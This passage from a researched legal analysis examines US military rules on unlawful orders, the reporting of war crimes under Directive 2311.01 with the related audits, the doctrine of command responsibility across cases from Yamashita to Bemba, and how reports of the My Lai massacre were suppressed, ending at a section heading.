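Maurer's proposed statute would define an order as unlawful if, among other things, it directs a crime, violates federal law or a treaty, or exceeds the authority of the person giving it. He finds nothing in the current trial manual's description of a lawful order that would make an order to strike a boat unlawful from the drone operator's position. The order comes through the chain of command, concerns a military mission and does not violate the operator's own rights. Under his proposed definition, the order would be unlawful if Russell or Saul is right.

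But the operator would still have to judge whether the United States is in an armed conflict and how far the president's powers extend. Maurer would also stop soldiers from inferring that an order is lawful solely from rank, routine or trust, the cues he suspects they mostly use now. Without those cues, an operator could be prosecuted for firing if the strike was illegal, or for refusing if it was legal.

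Maurer's proposed offence of giving unlawful orders would be more useful here, because it also covers anyone subject to military law who knowingly passes one on, even if the order began with a president or defence secretary. It could therefore apply to an admiral who relayed an illegal order to strike a boat. He concedes that Trump would not sign such a law.

Nohle proposes giving soldiers a legal right to refuse orders that they honestly and reasonably believe exceed the legal powers of the person giving them, including orders to fight a war of aggression or a war that Congress had to approve but did not. Courts would have to hear the soldiers' arguments. She objects that international law has held soldiers responsible for their own crimes since Nuremberg without giving them a matching right to avoid taking part in illegal operations. Under her rule, a boat-strike operator would have a strong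 case, since most expert commentators consider the strikes illegal. Watada could at least have made his argument in court.

Critics object that this would give soldiers a say in decisions that belong to elected civilians. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, warns that "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity." Officers who could decline any policy they had reasonable legal doubts about might one day decline the lawful orders of a president they disliked. For lawful orders that seem to endanger the constitutional system, Shulkitas would have officers send their concerns in writing to the commander, copy an inspector general, and leave the decision to the commander. That would preserve evidence of a pattern that no single officer can see. In the case of a boat strike, this procedure would record the objection but would not save the people on board.

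Nohle answers the fear that a right to refuse would lead to mass refusal by citing psychological research, which finds that people tend to obey even without a legal duty and that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to their comrades and superiors. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that the right would change fewer decisions than she hopes. It might mainly protect the few who would have refused anyway.

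*Refusing Unlawful Orders*, by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points out that people who refuse an order face prosecution led by the same chain of command that issued it. It proposes trying these cases outside the chain of command, as Congress has already arranged for sexual assault. The commander who wanted a boat strike would then not control the prosecution of an operator who refused to carry it out.

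Military law already offers some protection, because a commander who is personally the accuser may not convene the court-martial. Moving every disobedience case to outside prosecutors would also burden them with minor cases, such as a soldier's refusal to clean a barracks, so Congress would probably have to limit the change to cases where the accused claims that the order was criminal. The harder problem is that the specialist prosecutors report to the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who answer to the defence secretary. The reform would therefore protect an operator from a vindictive colonel much better than from a defence secretary who had approved the strike himself. Her commander could still take her off the job and write her a poor evaluation without a trial.

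## How is a war crime supposed to be reported in the US military?

An American soldier who learns of a possible war crime must report it to his commander. The report then goes up the chain of command to the combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of all American forces in a region such as the Middle East, who informs the Secretary of Defense. Section 4 of Department of Defense Directive 2311.01, issued in July 2020, sets out these steps. Audits by the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) and the Government Accountability Office (*DOD Law of War Policies*, 2024) examined how well commands follow them, and both found allegations that never reached the senior officials who should have received them.

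### From the patrol to the Pentagon

In the farm case, Private Reed shot a prisoner on his sergeant's order and told his captain two days later. Everyone on the patrol had a duty to report the killing, because the directive covers all service members, civilian employees and contractors who work for or accompany the department's forces.

Personnel must report every "reportable incident", defined as one that a commander or other responsible official determines, on credible information, potentially involves a war crime or another violation of the law of war. This definition is slightly circular, because on a literal reading a private has nothing to report until an officer has judged the incident. Ney's overview supports the sensible reading, in which soldiers report potential violations and commanders assess them.

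The definition also covers conduct outside armed conflict that would be a war crime within one. This matters for the boat strikes, because a service member who saw the second missile kill two shipwrecked men could not justify failing to report it by arguing that the United States was not at war with drug traffickers.

The captain must decide whether Reed's account is credible, meaning that a reasonable commander would think it "sufficiently accurate to warrant further review". GAO says he should consider how reliable the source has been, how the source obtained the information, and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it. He "need not determine that a potential violation occurred". Reed was there, and few people falsely accuse themselves of murder. The sergeant will contradict him, but two conflicting accounts of a prisoner's death justify further review. The killing is therefore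 a reportable incident, and the captain must report it immediately through the battalion, the brigade and the headquarters above them to the combatant commander.

The combatant commander must then use the fastest available means to inform the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and the civilian secretary of the service involved. If the patrol belonged to special operations forces, he must also tell the head of Special Operations Command. The Chairman's Instruction 5810.01 adds the National Joint Operations/Intelligence Center, a watch centre in the Pentagon, to the list of recipients. Its staff alert the department's top lawyer, its inspector general, and the officials responsible for policy, intelligence, public affairs and relations with Congress.

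The combatant commander must also keep a central collection of reportable incidents, with the results of any investigation, and update it at least every six months. The Secretary of Defense must have access to it.

### Two safeguards

Under paragraph 4.2.c, a captain who does not believe Reed must still forward the allegation to the combatant commander, along with his finding that it is not credible. An officer who misjudges a witness therefore cannot end the matter alone, and headquarters can notice if it receives several "not credible" allegations about the same platoon. But the rule depends on the captain to send the report, and if he ordered the shooting and tells nobody about Reed's visit, headquarters has no record showing that a report is missing.

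Under paragraph 4.1.c, Reed can report to someone else, such as the military police, a judge advocate or an inspector general. Whoever receives his report must immediately forward it to and through their own chain of command and, where appropriate, the chain of command of the accused. If Reed reports to the judge advocate who advises the brigade commander, the report starts two levels above the captain, so the captain can no longer stop it.

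This works less well if the suspect is senior. If Reed's complaint concerns the brigade commander, the judge advocate's own chain of command begins with that commander. The recipient has to notify the accused's chain only "where appropriate", which leaves some room to avoid tipping off a suspect there, but the duty to report through the recipient's own chain has no such limit. Federal law protects Reed from reprisal whichever route he takes, but that protection does not guarantee that anyone will act on his report.

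### The penalty for silence

The directive binds the whole department, and the services and combatant commands carry it out through their own regulations. Its reporting rules set no penalty for a soldier who fails to report a war crime. A prosecutor would have to rely on the Uniform Code of Military Justice, most likely Article 92, which covers both disobeying regulations and neglecting a duty.

Violating a general regulation can bring up to two years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge. That charge is uncertain here, because the Manual for Courts-Martial excludes regulations that only give general guidance, and the defence could argue that the directive mainly addresses organisations. Neglect of duty is easier to prove. The prosecutor must show that the soldier had a duty to report, that he knew of it or reasonably should have known, and that he failed to do it. The ordinary maximum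 is six months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge if the failure was wilful, or three months' confinement if it was negligent.

These penalties are light compared with the five years a soldier risks in peacetime for wilfully disobeying an officer's lawful command. A soldier who deliberately fails to report a murder risks six months.

Lying about a war crime carries more legal risk than staying silent. Private Hall, who refused to shoot but went along with the sergeant's story, could face up to five years in prison for making a false official statement if he told an investigator that the prisoner had reached for a weapon. Actively hiding a serious crime is also an offence, punishable by up to three years, but failing to report the crime does not by itself count as hiding it.

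Training also matters because a soldier can be charged with neglect if he should have known about the duty. A soldier whose unit never taught him about it has a better defence than one who heard about it before every deployment.

### What changed after 1974

Atrocities in Vietnam, including My Lai and a Marine patrol's killing of women and children at Son Thang in 1970, prompted the first directive in 1974. VanLandingham credits that directive with creating a real programme, because it connected training, reporting and investigation and made particular offices responsible for each. The Department of Defense replaced it in 1979 and has replaced it three more times since. The table compares the current rules with the 1998 and 2006 versions, both titled *DoD Law of War Program*.

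| Version | What commanders must report | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Any "possible, suspected, or alleged violation" | Higher authorities had to request a formal investigation of every reportable incident |
| 2006 | A possible, suspected or alleged violation "for which there is credible information", a phrase the directive left undefined | Higher authorities had to request one from military criminal investigators for every reportable incident |
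| 2020 | Incidents that credible information, now defined, suggests may be violations. Other allegations go to the combatant commander with a finding that they are not credible | Only where warranted |

The 1998 version already gave the option of reporting to the military police, a judge advocate or an inspector general. The 2006 version explicitly required contractors to report too, and let them go straight to the combatant commander.

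The undefined phrase in the 2006 version caused the most problems. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, officials at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, thought it meant they had to confirm that an allegation was credible before reporting it. Reports that were supposed to be immediate could therefore wait until an investigation finished. The 2020 definition removed this excuse for delay, and commanders must now also forward allegations they don't believe.

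But the 2020 version also gave commanders more discretion over who investigates. Under the 1998 rules, Reed's report should have led to a request for a formal investigation whatever his captain thought of it. The change had some justification, since some violations are minor and criminal investigators have more serious work to do. Separate rules still require commanders to refer suspected murders to criminal investigators. The added discretion matters most when a commander describes a killing as a lawful act of combat and so sees no crime to refer.

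### The 2021 evaluation

The inspector general examined two headquarters, Central Command and Special Operations Command, which trains and supplies special operations forces. The evaluation compared the headquarters' policies, training materials, exercises and reporting records with the department's rules. It did not try to establish whether any particular allegation was true.

More than a year after the 2020 directive, both headquarters still had regulations based on the old one. So did the Joint Chiefs, whose instruction 5810.01 dated from 2010. The task forces in Afghanistan and in Iraq and Syria were not forwarding allegations they judged not credible, although paragraph 4.2.c now required it.

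The evaluators also read 15 training briefings from special operations headquarters and found faults in how 11 covered reporting. Four had no guidance on reporting violations. Ten did not mention that soldiers could report outside their chain of command, and eight did not make clear that the duty covered violations by allies and enemies. In Afghanistan, the evaluators read the last three versions of a standard briefing that the command's lawyers gave to units. The two most recent did not cover reporting possible violations, and none of the three mentioned channels outside the chain of command.

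In one Marine special operations exercise, partner forces appeared to have killed someone unlawfully, and over several days the unit commander had to report the killing and his superior had to order an investigation. Central Command, by contrast, could not document any exercise that made its staff practise reporting a violation. Its lawyers said they concentrated on preventing violations when planning strikes. Prevention is more important than reporting, but concentrating on it leaves staff without practice in what to do after a violation has occurred.

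Between January 2018 and December 2020, special operations units in Central Command's region reported ten allegations of violations, all against their own personnel. Neither command classified any of them as a reportable incident, because officials thought none was based on credible information. As a precaution, they still reported all ten to the Joint Staff and senior civilian officials through a different procedure.

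Neither command forwarded two further allegations as law-of-war reports. The first came from a man with professional training in the law of war and access through his job to extensive data about the incident. He reported it to his supervisor, who did not pass it on. On 5 August 2019 he complained to the department's hotline, and the next day the inspector general's office sent the complaint to Central Command's own inspector general. Central Command had already reported the incident as a possible case of civilian casualties and saw no need for a separate law-of-war report. Seven months after the incident, a formal administrative inquiry, in which an officer appointed by a commander gathers the facts, concluded that the allegation was not credible.

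The evaluators thought that Central Command should have judged the allegation's credibility by the initial information and the quality of the source. An early casualty assessment had already failed to establish whether the incident was lawful and had recommended a formal inquiry. On that evidence, the allegation was credible when the man made it. When his supervisor ignored him, he took his complaint outside the command, as a soldier should, but it was sent back there after one day.

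The second complaint, in September 2020, alleged inconsistencies in an inquiry that had already ended. The evaluators thought the duty to report this complaint was less clear, but they still thought the command should have reported it.

The commands accepted only some of the recommendations. Central Command issued a new regulation in November 2021, which GAO later found matched the department's rules. But Central Command refused to review its subordinates' training regularly, calling this a "significant and un-resourced burden". The deputy head of Special Operations Command argued that its policy could not conflict with the department's directive because the policy was how the command had adopted that directive. His staff had already told the evaluators that they were revising the policy, and the command issued a new version in March 2023. The Joint Staff promised to update instruction 5810.01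 by January 2022, but GAO was still citing the 2010 edition in February 2024.

### Forty-seven allegations

In the same month as the inspector general's report, The New York Times reported that the military had hidden a 2019 airstrike at Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of civilians. Three members of Congress asked GAO to examine the reporting system. Its auditors asked eight military and Pentagon bodies for every allegation of a law-of-war violation by American personnel in the Middle East and Africa from 2012 to 2022. They then compared the answers to remove duplicates and see which bodies had kept records of which allegations.

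They found 47 allegations, 46 from Central Command's region and one from Africa Command's. GAO calls this a minimum because the records were incomplete, and it did not investigate whether any allegation was true. The task force that fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria alone carried out at least 35,045 strikes between August 2014 and December 2021. Comparing the two figures cannot show how many violations went unreported, because a strike that kills civilians may be lawful and some allegations may have had nothing to do with strikes.

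The missing records are better evidence of a problem. Central Command's files lacked nine of the 46 allegations from its own region, and it could not find the document it had used to track allegations in 2017. Other bodies had 17 allegations on file from the Iraq and Syria task force's area, but the task force could produce records of only two of them. The Pentagon watch centre could not find four reports that commands had apparently sent it, so its staff had not sent the required notices to senior leaders. Officials there suggested that human error was the cause. No office above the combatant commands kept a complete set of records.

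These failures weaken the safeguard in paragraph 4.2.c. Forwarding a doubtful allegation is useful because someone at headquarters may later compare it with another. If a 2015 report about a unit has been lost by 2018, an officer reading a second report about the same unit will think it is the first.

The auditors also found that Africa Command was using an instruction last updated in 2014. The instruction did not define credible information or tell units to forward allegations they thought were not credible. Officials waited for formal investigations to finish before deciding whether an allegation was credible, a practice the inspector general had criticised at Central Command. Officials said other priorities had come before updating the instruction.

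GAO assessed training more favourably than the inspector general did. The examples it read from each service included the duty to report, and an Army package also mentioned other channels, such as the military police. Officials at the special operations headquarters for Africa said everyone knew they had to report a suspected violation. Their statements are weaker evidence than the briefings themselves because the officials were assessing their own commands.

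The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. Africa Command corrected its instruction, and GAO closed that recommendation after receiving the evidence in October 2024. The other recommendation, for a system that keeps all allegations, was still open in July 2026. In August 2025 the department argued that guidance from August 2023 already met the need. GAO compared that guidance with the older text, found little difference, and rejected the argument.

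### The position in 2026

Directive 2311.01 was still in force in August 2026, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), as updated in July 2023, still quoted in its footnotes the 2006 reporting rules that the directive had replaced three years earlier. An officer relying on those footnotes would not learn that he must forward allegations even if he does not believe them.

The larger change has been to a separate programme on civilian harm. It covers deaths and injuries from lawful as well as unlawful attacks, so it is not a system for reporting war crimes. But federal law requires the department to give the public a way to submit allegations of civilian casualties, so relatives of the dead or a human rights group can raise a case when no soldier has. Staff who assess civilian harm can also uncover possible violations, as in the first hotline case, where the casualty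 assessment recommended a formal inquiry.

In August 2022 the department published a plan to improve this work, with 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. It hired specialist staff, issued a department-wide policy and began building a shared database of incidents. In 2023 it also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence within the Army. The department, which the government now also calls the Department of War, described the center to Congress as its focal point for civilian casualties.

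In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The Department of War Inspector General (2026), which also carried out the 2021 evaluation, reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four by the time of the proposals, but had fully completed none by the deadline. The proposals do not explain the whole failure, because the programme already had problems, including slow hiring and weak direction from its steering committee.

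The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision on either proposal by April 2026, but parts of the department had already begun winding the programme down. They stopped holding steering committee meetings and ended funding for the database, which was due to start operating in October 2025. The centre lost staff and leaders, and many civilian-harm specialists elsewhere left or moved to other work. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

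The inspector general concluded that the department may no longer comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The department's head of policy replied that reviews of the centre and the policy were under way, but disagreed that a plan was needed. The inspector general listed the recommendation as unresolved and asked for a fuller answer by 12 June 2026.

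## When is a commander criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes?

A commander who orders a war crime is as guilty as the soldier who carries it out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he can also be guilty of a crime he never ordered. The prosecutor must prove that he had effective control over the offenders, that he knew of the crime or had whatever lesser notice the law requires, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, punish or report it. Courts mostly agree on the control requirement, but since 1945 they have disagreed about what level of knowledge to require. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges also split three to two over how much a commander must do.

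### Control and the duty to act

Effective control is the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime, whatever the superior's rank. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, who ran a tea factory, partly for crimes his employees committed during the 1994 genocide. Fellmeth and Crawford (2022), in *“Reason to know” in the international law of command responsibility*, write that the judges considered his power to fire workers critical. In the farm case, the captain has effective control because he can relieve the sergeant and start a case against him. A judge advocate at brigade headquarters may outrank the captain but commands nobody on the patrol. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose extending the doctrine to AI targeting systems by treating them as a commander's "digital subordinates".

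A commander must try to prevent crimes he expects and must punish or report those that have already happened. The Yugoslavia tribunal held, in a ruling included in the Case Matrix Network's digest of international judgments, that a commander who let a crime happen cannot make up for that failure by punishing the offenders afterwards. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains that the doctrine is not strict liability, so a commander who took the reasonable steps available to him is not guilty even if his soldiers still committed crimes.

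### Yamashita

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender in September 1945. During those months his troops massacred civilians and starved and executed prisoners, and the trial record documented more than 30,000 deaths. He told an American military commission in Manila that American attacks had cut his communications and that he had known nothing about the crimes.

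The commission sentenced him to death in December 1945. Its members called it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but held that he may be criminally liable when atrocities are widespread and he makes no real effort to discover and stop them.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted Yamashita for what he knew or for what he failed to find out. Smidt, in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond* (2000), rejects the view that the commission held Yamashita strictly liable. He cites evidence that the crimes followed a similar pattern in different areas, that prisoners were starving within walking distance of Yamashita's headquarters, and that Yamashita had personally ordered the summary execution of 2,000 suspected guerrillas. Fellmeth and Crawford reply that the commission found no direct proof of knowledge and inferred it from the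 scale and closeness of the crimes.

In February 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try Yamashita. The ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* reprints the opinions. The majority held that the law of war requires a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops, but it did not weigh the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the Americans had destroyed Yamashita's ability to command and then condemned him for "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". American forces hanged Yamashita later that month.

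Murphy's objection is strongest for a general whose radios no longer work. It did not help the German generals in the Hostages case, whose headquarters received reports every day. Wilhelm List claimed that many reports had arrived while he was away. The American judges answered that reports are made for the commander's benefit, so a commander who fails to read them, or to ask for more when they are plainly inadequate, breaches his duty.

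### Medina

The US Army adopted a similar rule in its 1956 manual on land warfare, under which a commander is responsible for a war crime if he "has actual knowledge, or should have knowledge", through reports or other means, and fails to act. Fifteen years later, an Army judge gave a much narrower instruction in the trial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had carried out the killings at My Lai.

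Medina spent most of the morning at his command post, about 150 metres from the village. According to the judge's summary, published by Famous Trials, an online archive of court documents, the prosecution argued that by about half past nine or ten he knew his men were killing civilians, from what he saw and heard and from a conversation with a Sergeant Minh. He could have stopped them by radio, but did not order a cease-fire until late in the morning. The defence said that he had seen only a few bodies, which he attributed to artillery and helicopter fire, and that he ordered the cease-fire as soon as he suspected the truth.

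The judge, Colonel Kenneth Howard, told the panel that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act". They could not infer that Medina knew from his position as commander alone. He was also not liable for anyone killed before he found out, so the case depended on timing. Bigart (1971), covering the trial for The New York Times, found the witnesses hazy about when the mass killings and the cease-fire had happened. The panel acquitted Medina of all charges after 68 minutes, according to Time's *Medina Goes Free*.

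The Army charges its own soldiers with ordinary offences under the Uniform Code rather than with violations of the law of war. Smidt explains that the manual stated the Army's view of international law and did not create a crime for which a court-martial could convict an American. Howard had reduced the main charge from murder to involuntary manslaughter, so the prosecution had to show that Medina's inaction caused deaths. In their brief, the prosecutors quoted the manual's "should have knowledge" standard but conceded that a commander is criminally responsible only if he knowingly takes part or knowingly fails to intervene.

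Fellmeth and Crawford cite several scholars who think Howard's instruction was wrong even under the American military law of the time. Their criticism is reasonable as a matter of policy, because the Army could have charged Medina under the law of war. But the Army charged him with manslaughter, which makes the instruction easier to defend.

### From "had information" to "should have known"

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, was the first treaty to define command responsibility. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or was going to commit a breach, and if they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 adds duties to prevent, suppress and report breaches. During the negotiations, the United States proposed the stricter wording "should reasonably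 have known". According to Fellmeth and Crawford, the published debates contain no explanation of why the delegates chose the narrower wording.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's 1993 statute covered superiors who "knew or had reason to know" of their subordinates' crimes. The tribunal's appeal judges held in 2001 that a commander must have had some information that put him on notice, and that failing to look for information was not enough to make him responsible. The information need not identify a particular crime. According to a ruling that the Case Matrix Network quotes, it need only be "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry.

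Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who knew of subordinates' crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of them. In 2009, judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) interpreted this as requiring commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even without any warning. Article 28 also requires that the crime result from the commander's failure to control his forces properly, a condition the Yugoslavia tribunal did not impose.

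Scholars disagree about how much the change in wording matters. Narayanan (2025) treats "had reason to know" and "should have known" as different standards. Fellmeth and Crawford think they amount to the same thing, since a commander who supervises his troops normally will receive the warning signs. Their reasoning holds for a diligent commander, but a court still has to decide how to treat one who did not supervise at all.

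### A captain who asks no questions

Suppose the patrol had already killed two captives before the prisoner at the farm. A month before the farm killing, a clerk told the captain that the sergeant's men had shot them beside a road, and a driver repeated the story a week later. The captain did not question the sergeant, check the patrol's report or tell anyone. A different captain never visits his patrols, and his soldiers have learned to tell him nothing, so no rumour reaches him. The table shows whether each captain would be criminally responsible for the farm killing.

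| Standard | Knowledge required | Captain who heard rumours | Captain who stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita commission, 1945 | No exact test; widespread crimes and no effective attempt to discover them | Doubtful, because two incidents are not widespread | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Medina instruction, 1971 | Actual knowledge | Not guilty, unless the panel infers that he believed the rumours | Not guilty |
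| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Knowledge, or information that should have led him to the conclusion | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | Knowledge, or information alarming enough to justify inquiry | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Knowledge, or that he should have known | Guilty | Probably guilty |

Under American law, the result for the first captain could change if he avoided asking because he feared the answer. American judges sometimes tell jurors that they may treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. Otherwise, his most likely offence is neglect of duty.

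Fellmeth and Crawford draw on psychological research to argue that a commander can signal that he tolerates war crimes without ordering them. The sergeant, who knows that the story has spread through the company and that the captain has not mentioned it, may reasonably take the silence as permission. If so, the captain's silence helped to cause the farm killing, and "carelessness" understates his part in it.

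The United States is bound by neither treaty but accepts command responsibility as part of customary law. The ICRC summarises the customary standard as "knew, or had reason to know", although some scholars think custom still requires actual knowledge. American courts apply different standards to different people. Under the U.S. Code, military commissions, which try captured foreign fighters, may convict a superior who "knew, had reason to know, or should have known". In 2002 a federal judge in Florida gave jurors a similar test in a civil case, and they held two retired Salvadoran generals liable for torture. The Medina instruction, by contrast, protects American officers tried by court-martial.

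This difference is hard to defend on principle. Mills, in the *Willamette Law Review*, urges the American military to adopt command responsibility for its own officers, noting that corporate executives already answer for bribery by their subordinates. But the bribery law Mills uses as a model requires actual knowledge or conscious avoidance of it, so it would cover the captain who heard rumours but perhaps not the one who stayed away. Convicting a merely negligent officer of murder also seems out of proportion to his fault. Germany's 2002 code of international crimes avoids this by punishing as a perpetrator only a commander who knowingly lets a crime happen. Negligent supervision is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of three years, and failing to report a subordinate's crime is another, with a maximum of five.

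### Bemba and reasonable measures

Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese rebel movement, sent about 1,500 fighters into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to help its president resist a coup. They murdered, raped and looted until they withdrew the following March. In March 2016 the ICC convicted Bemba, as the fighters' commander, of war crimes and crimes against humanity, and later sentenced him to 18 years. The trial judges found that he actually knew of the crimes, so they did not need to consider whether he should have known.

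Bemba set up an inquiry, warned his troops in a speech, had several soldiers tried for looting, and wrote to a United Nations representative and a human rights organisation about the allegations. The trial judges thought these measures were grossly inadequate and that he had taken them mainly to protect his movement's reputation. Nobody had stood trial for murder or rape. He could have investigated properly, removed commanders or withdrawn the force sooner.

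In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him. The majority found that the conviction covered acts outside the charges, and that the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander based in Congo to investigate in another country. They also criticised the weight the trial judges gave to his motives, since a commander who acts to protect his reputation may still take adequate measures. In their view, a court cannot simply list everything a commander might have done. He may weigh costs and benefits and choose the measure that least disrupts his operations, if he can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes.

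The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought that Bemba had real authority over his troops, that the supposed obstacles had little support in the evidence, and that the majority had abandoned the deference appeal judges normally give to trial judges who heard the witnesses.

The majority was right that hindsight makes it easy to think of further measures a commander could have taken. Its reasoning is more troubling if a commander can satisfy the law with a few trials for petty looting while more serious crimes continue. The acquittal does not go that far, because the majority found faults in the trial judges' reasoning and did not declare Bemba's response sufficient. The acquittal would do little to help the captain at the farm, who is there, has investigators available and needs only to forward Reed's account. If he quietly transferred the sergeant instead, he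 might prevent another killing by that patrol, but he would have neither punished nor reported this one.

### What a report does to the commander who receives it

After hearing Reed's account, the captain can no longer claim that he did not know. If he had heard nothing before, he can protect himself by passing it on and has little legal reason to hesitate, because under Article 28, submitting the matter to the competent authorities is a sufficient response to a crime that has already happened.

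The captain who heard the rumours is in a worse position. Investigators who interview Reed will probably also interview the clerk and the driver, and learn that the captain had been warned a month before the farm killing. Forwarding the report does not undo his failure to prevent that killing and may expose it, so he is safest if the report goes no further.

If commanders are liable only when they have actual knowledge of a crime, a captain benefits when his soldiers understand that he does not want to hear about prisoners. A "should have known" standard removes much of that benefit, but it also makes more commanders liable for crimes they previously ignored, which gives more of them a reason to conceal those crimes. Courts could reduce this incentive to conceal by giving substantial credit at sentencing to commanders who report late.

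In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that a commander is not liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took command. Under that ruling, a captain who took over the company after the killings could suppress Reed's report without incurring command responsibility, though an American captain would still break the reporting rules in Directive 2311.01.

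Trials are poor evidence of whether the doctrine prompts more reports than it suppresses, because prosecutors rarely learn of reports that commanders buried. A better test would compare reporting before and after a country adopted a stricter standard. But Britain and Australia both wrote versions of Article 28 into their criminal law in the early 2000s, shortly before long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A rise in reports could therefore reflect more fighting rather than greater willingness to report, and a fall could mean fewer crimes or better concealment. Adopting a stricter standard also doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it. In 2020 an Australian inquiry into special forces killings concluded that commanders' failure to look into suspicious behaviour did not warrant further investigation.

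## How were the reports of the My Lai massacre suppressed?

Officers at every level of the Americal Division, whose soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, helped keep the massacre from higher headquarters for a year. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, reported the killings within hours. Officers weakened his account as they passed it on by word of mouth, and it ended up with a colonel whose brigade had done the killing. Lieutenant General William Peers reconstructed these events for the Army in a report of March 1970. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) reprints the report's main volume in full, along with an original essay.

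### The morning of 16 March 1968

My Lai was one of several hamlets in Son My, a village near the coast that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, had long controlled. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker led a temporary task force of three companies against an enemy battalion that he believed was there. Captain Ernest Medina's company landed at about half past seven and met no resistance. Peers, relying only on American testimony, estimated that its soldiers killed at least 175 to 200 men, women and children, of whom he could confirm three or four as Viet Cong. One platoon took 70 to 80 villagers to a ditch and shot them. Soldiers from another company may have killed 90 more people in a nearby hamlet. Army criminal investigators thought the total could exceed 400, and The Nation (2018) puts it at 504.

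Thompson, a warrant officer, was flying a small scout helicopter low to find enemy troops for two armed helicopters to attack. His crew were Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. They saw wounded civilians and marked them with smoke so that the infantry would help. When they came back from refuelling at about nine, many of the wounded were dead. They watched Captain Medina prod a wounded woman with his foot, step back and shoot her. Medina later said he had fired in self-defence.

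At the ditch they saw between 50 and 100 bodies, and some people still alive among them. Thompson landed and asked a soldier to help the wounded. The soldier replied that the only way to help them was to kill them, which Thompson took for a joke. As the helicopter lifted off, Andreotta saw a sergeant shooting into the ditch.

Thompson next saw old men, women and children going into a bunker ahead of the advancing soldiers. He landed between the two groups, told his crew to cover him with their machine guns, and asked an officer to help him get the villagers out. The officer suggested using a hand grenade. Thompson told him to hold his men back, beckoned the villagers out and called down one of the armed helicopters, which flew them to safety in two trips. He then returned to the ditch, where his crew found a small child shielded by a young woman's body. They took the child to a hospital.

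### From the pilot to the general

Thompson landed at the task force's base between 11:00 and 11:30 and reported to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke. Other airmen supported his account, and some put the dead at more than 100. A specialist on duty in the operations van remembered hearing the word "murder". Watke remembered hearing about needless killing, mainly of women, children and old men, but not about the ditch or the captain. He thought his men were "over-dramatizing" and got the impression that about 30 civilians had died.

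Thompson belonged to an aviation battalion, so his report began outside the chain of command of the troops he accused. Watke thought about it for fifteen minutes and then told Barker, who commanded those troops. Barker showed no surprise and left for his helicopter. He later told Watke that he had found nothing to support the charge and that a few civilians had died in justifiable circumstances. Watke testified that he did not believe Barker, but he waited until ten that night to tell his own superior, Lieutenant Colonel Holladay. Holladay agonised over the matter and decided not to wake a general. Neither Watke nor Holladay sent a helicopter on a low pass over the hamlet or put the accusation in writing.

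The commanders already had reasons for suspicion. Colonel Oran Henderson, the new commander of the 11th Brigade, to which Barker's task force belonged, had flown over the area that morning and seen six to eight dead civilians. Barker's headquarters had reported 90 enemy dead in Medina's area by 8:40, while Medina's company had only one casualty, a man who had shot himself in the foot. By evening the task force was claiming 128 Viet Cong killed and three weapons captured. The American headquarters in Vietnam sent congratulations.

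At about half past three Henderson ordered Medina's company back through My Lai to count the dead civilians and find out how they had died. Medina objected that it was late and the area was mined. Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander, was listening on the radio and asked what was going on. Medina told him that 20 to 28 civilians had died, and Koster cancelled the order. Koster later cited the mines, the late hour, a shortage of helicopters and his doubt that soldiers could establish the cause of death as reasons not to go back that evening, but nobody went the next morning either.

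Holladay and Watke reported to Brigadier General George Young, an assistant division commander, at eight on 17 March. Young testified that they described civilians caught in crossfire and a confrontation between the pilot and the ground troops. Holladay and Watke insisted that they had told him about unnecessary killing. Peers believed them, because the killing had caused the confrontation and they had no reason to leave it out. He concluded that Young and Koster received a toned-down account that still alleged indiscriminate killing. They probably assumed that the allegation concerned the 20 to 28 deaths Koster already knew about.

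Standing orders from two higher headquarters required the division to report civilian casualties of this kind. Koster reported nothing and had Young tell Henderson to investigate.

### Henderson investigates his own brigade

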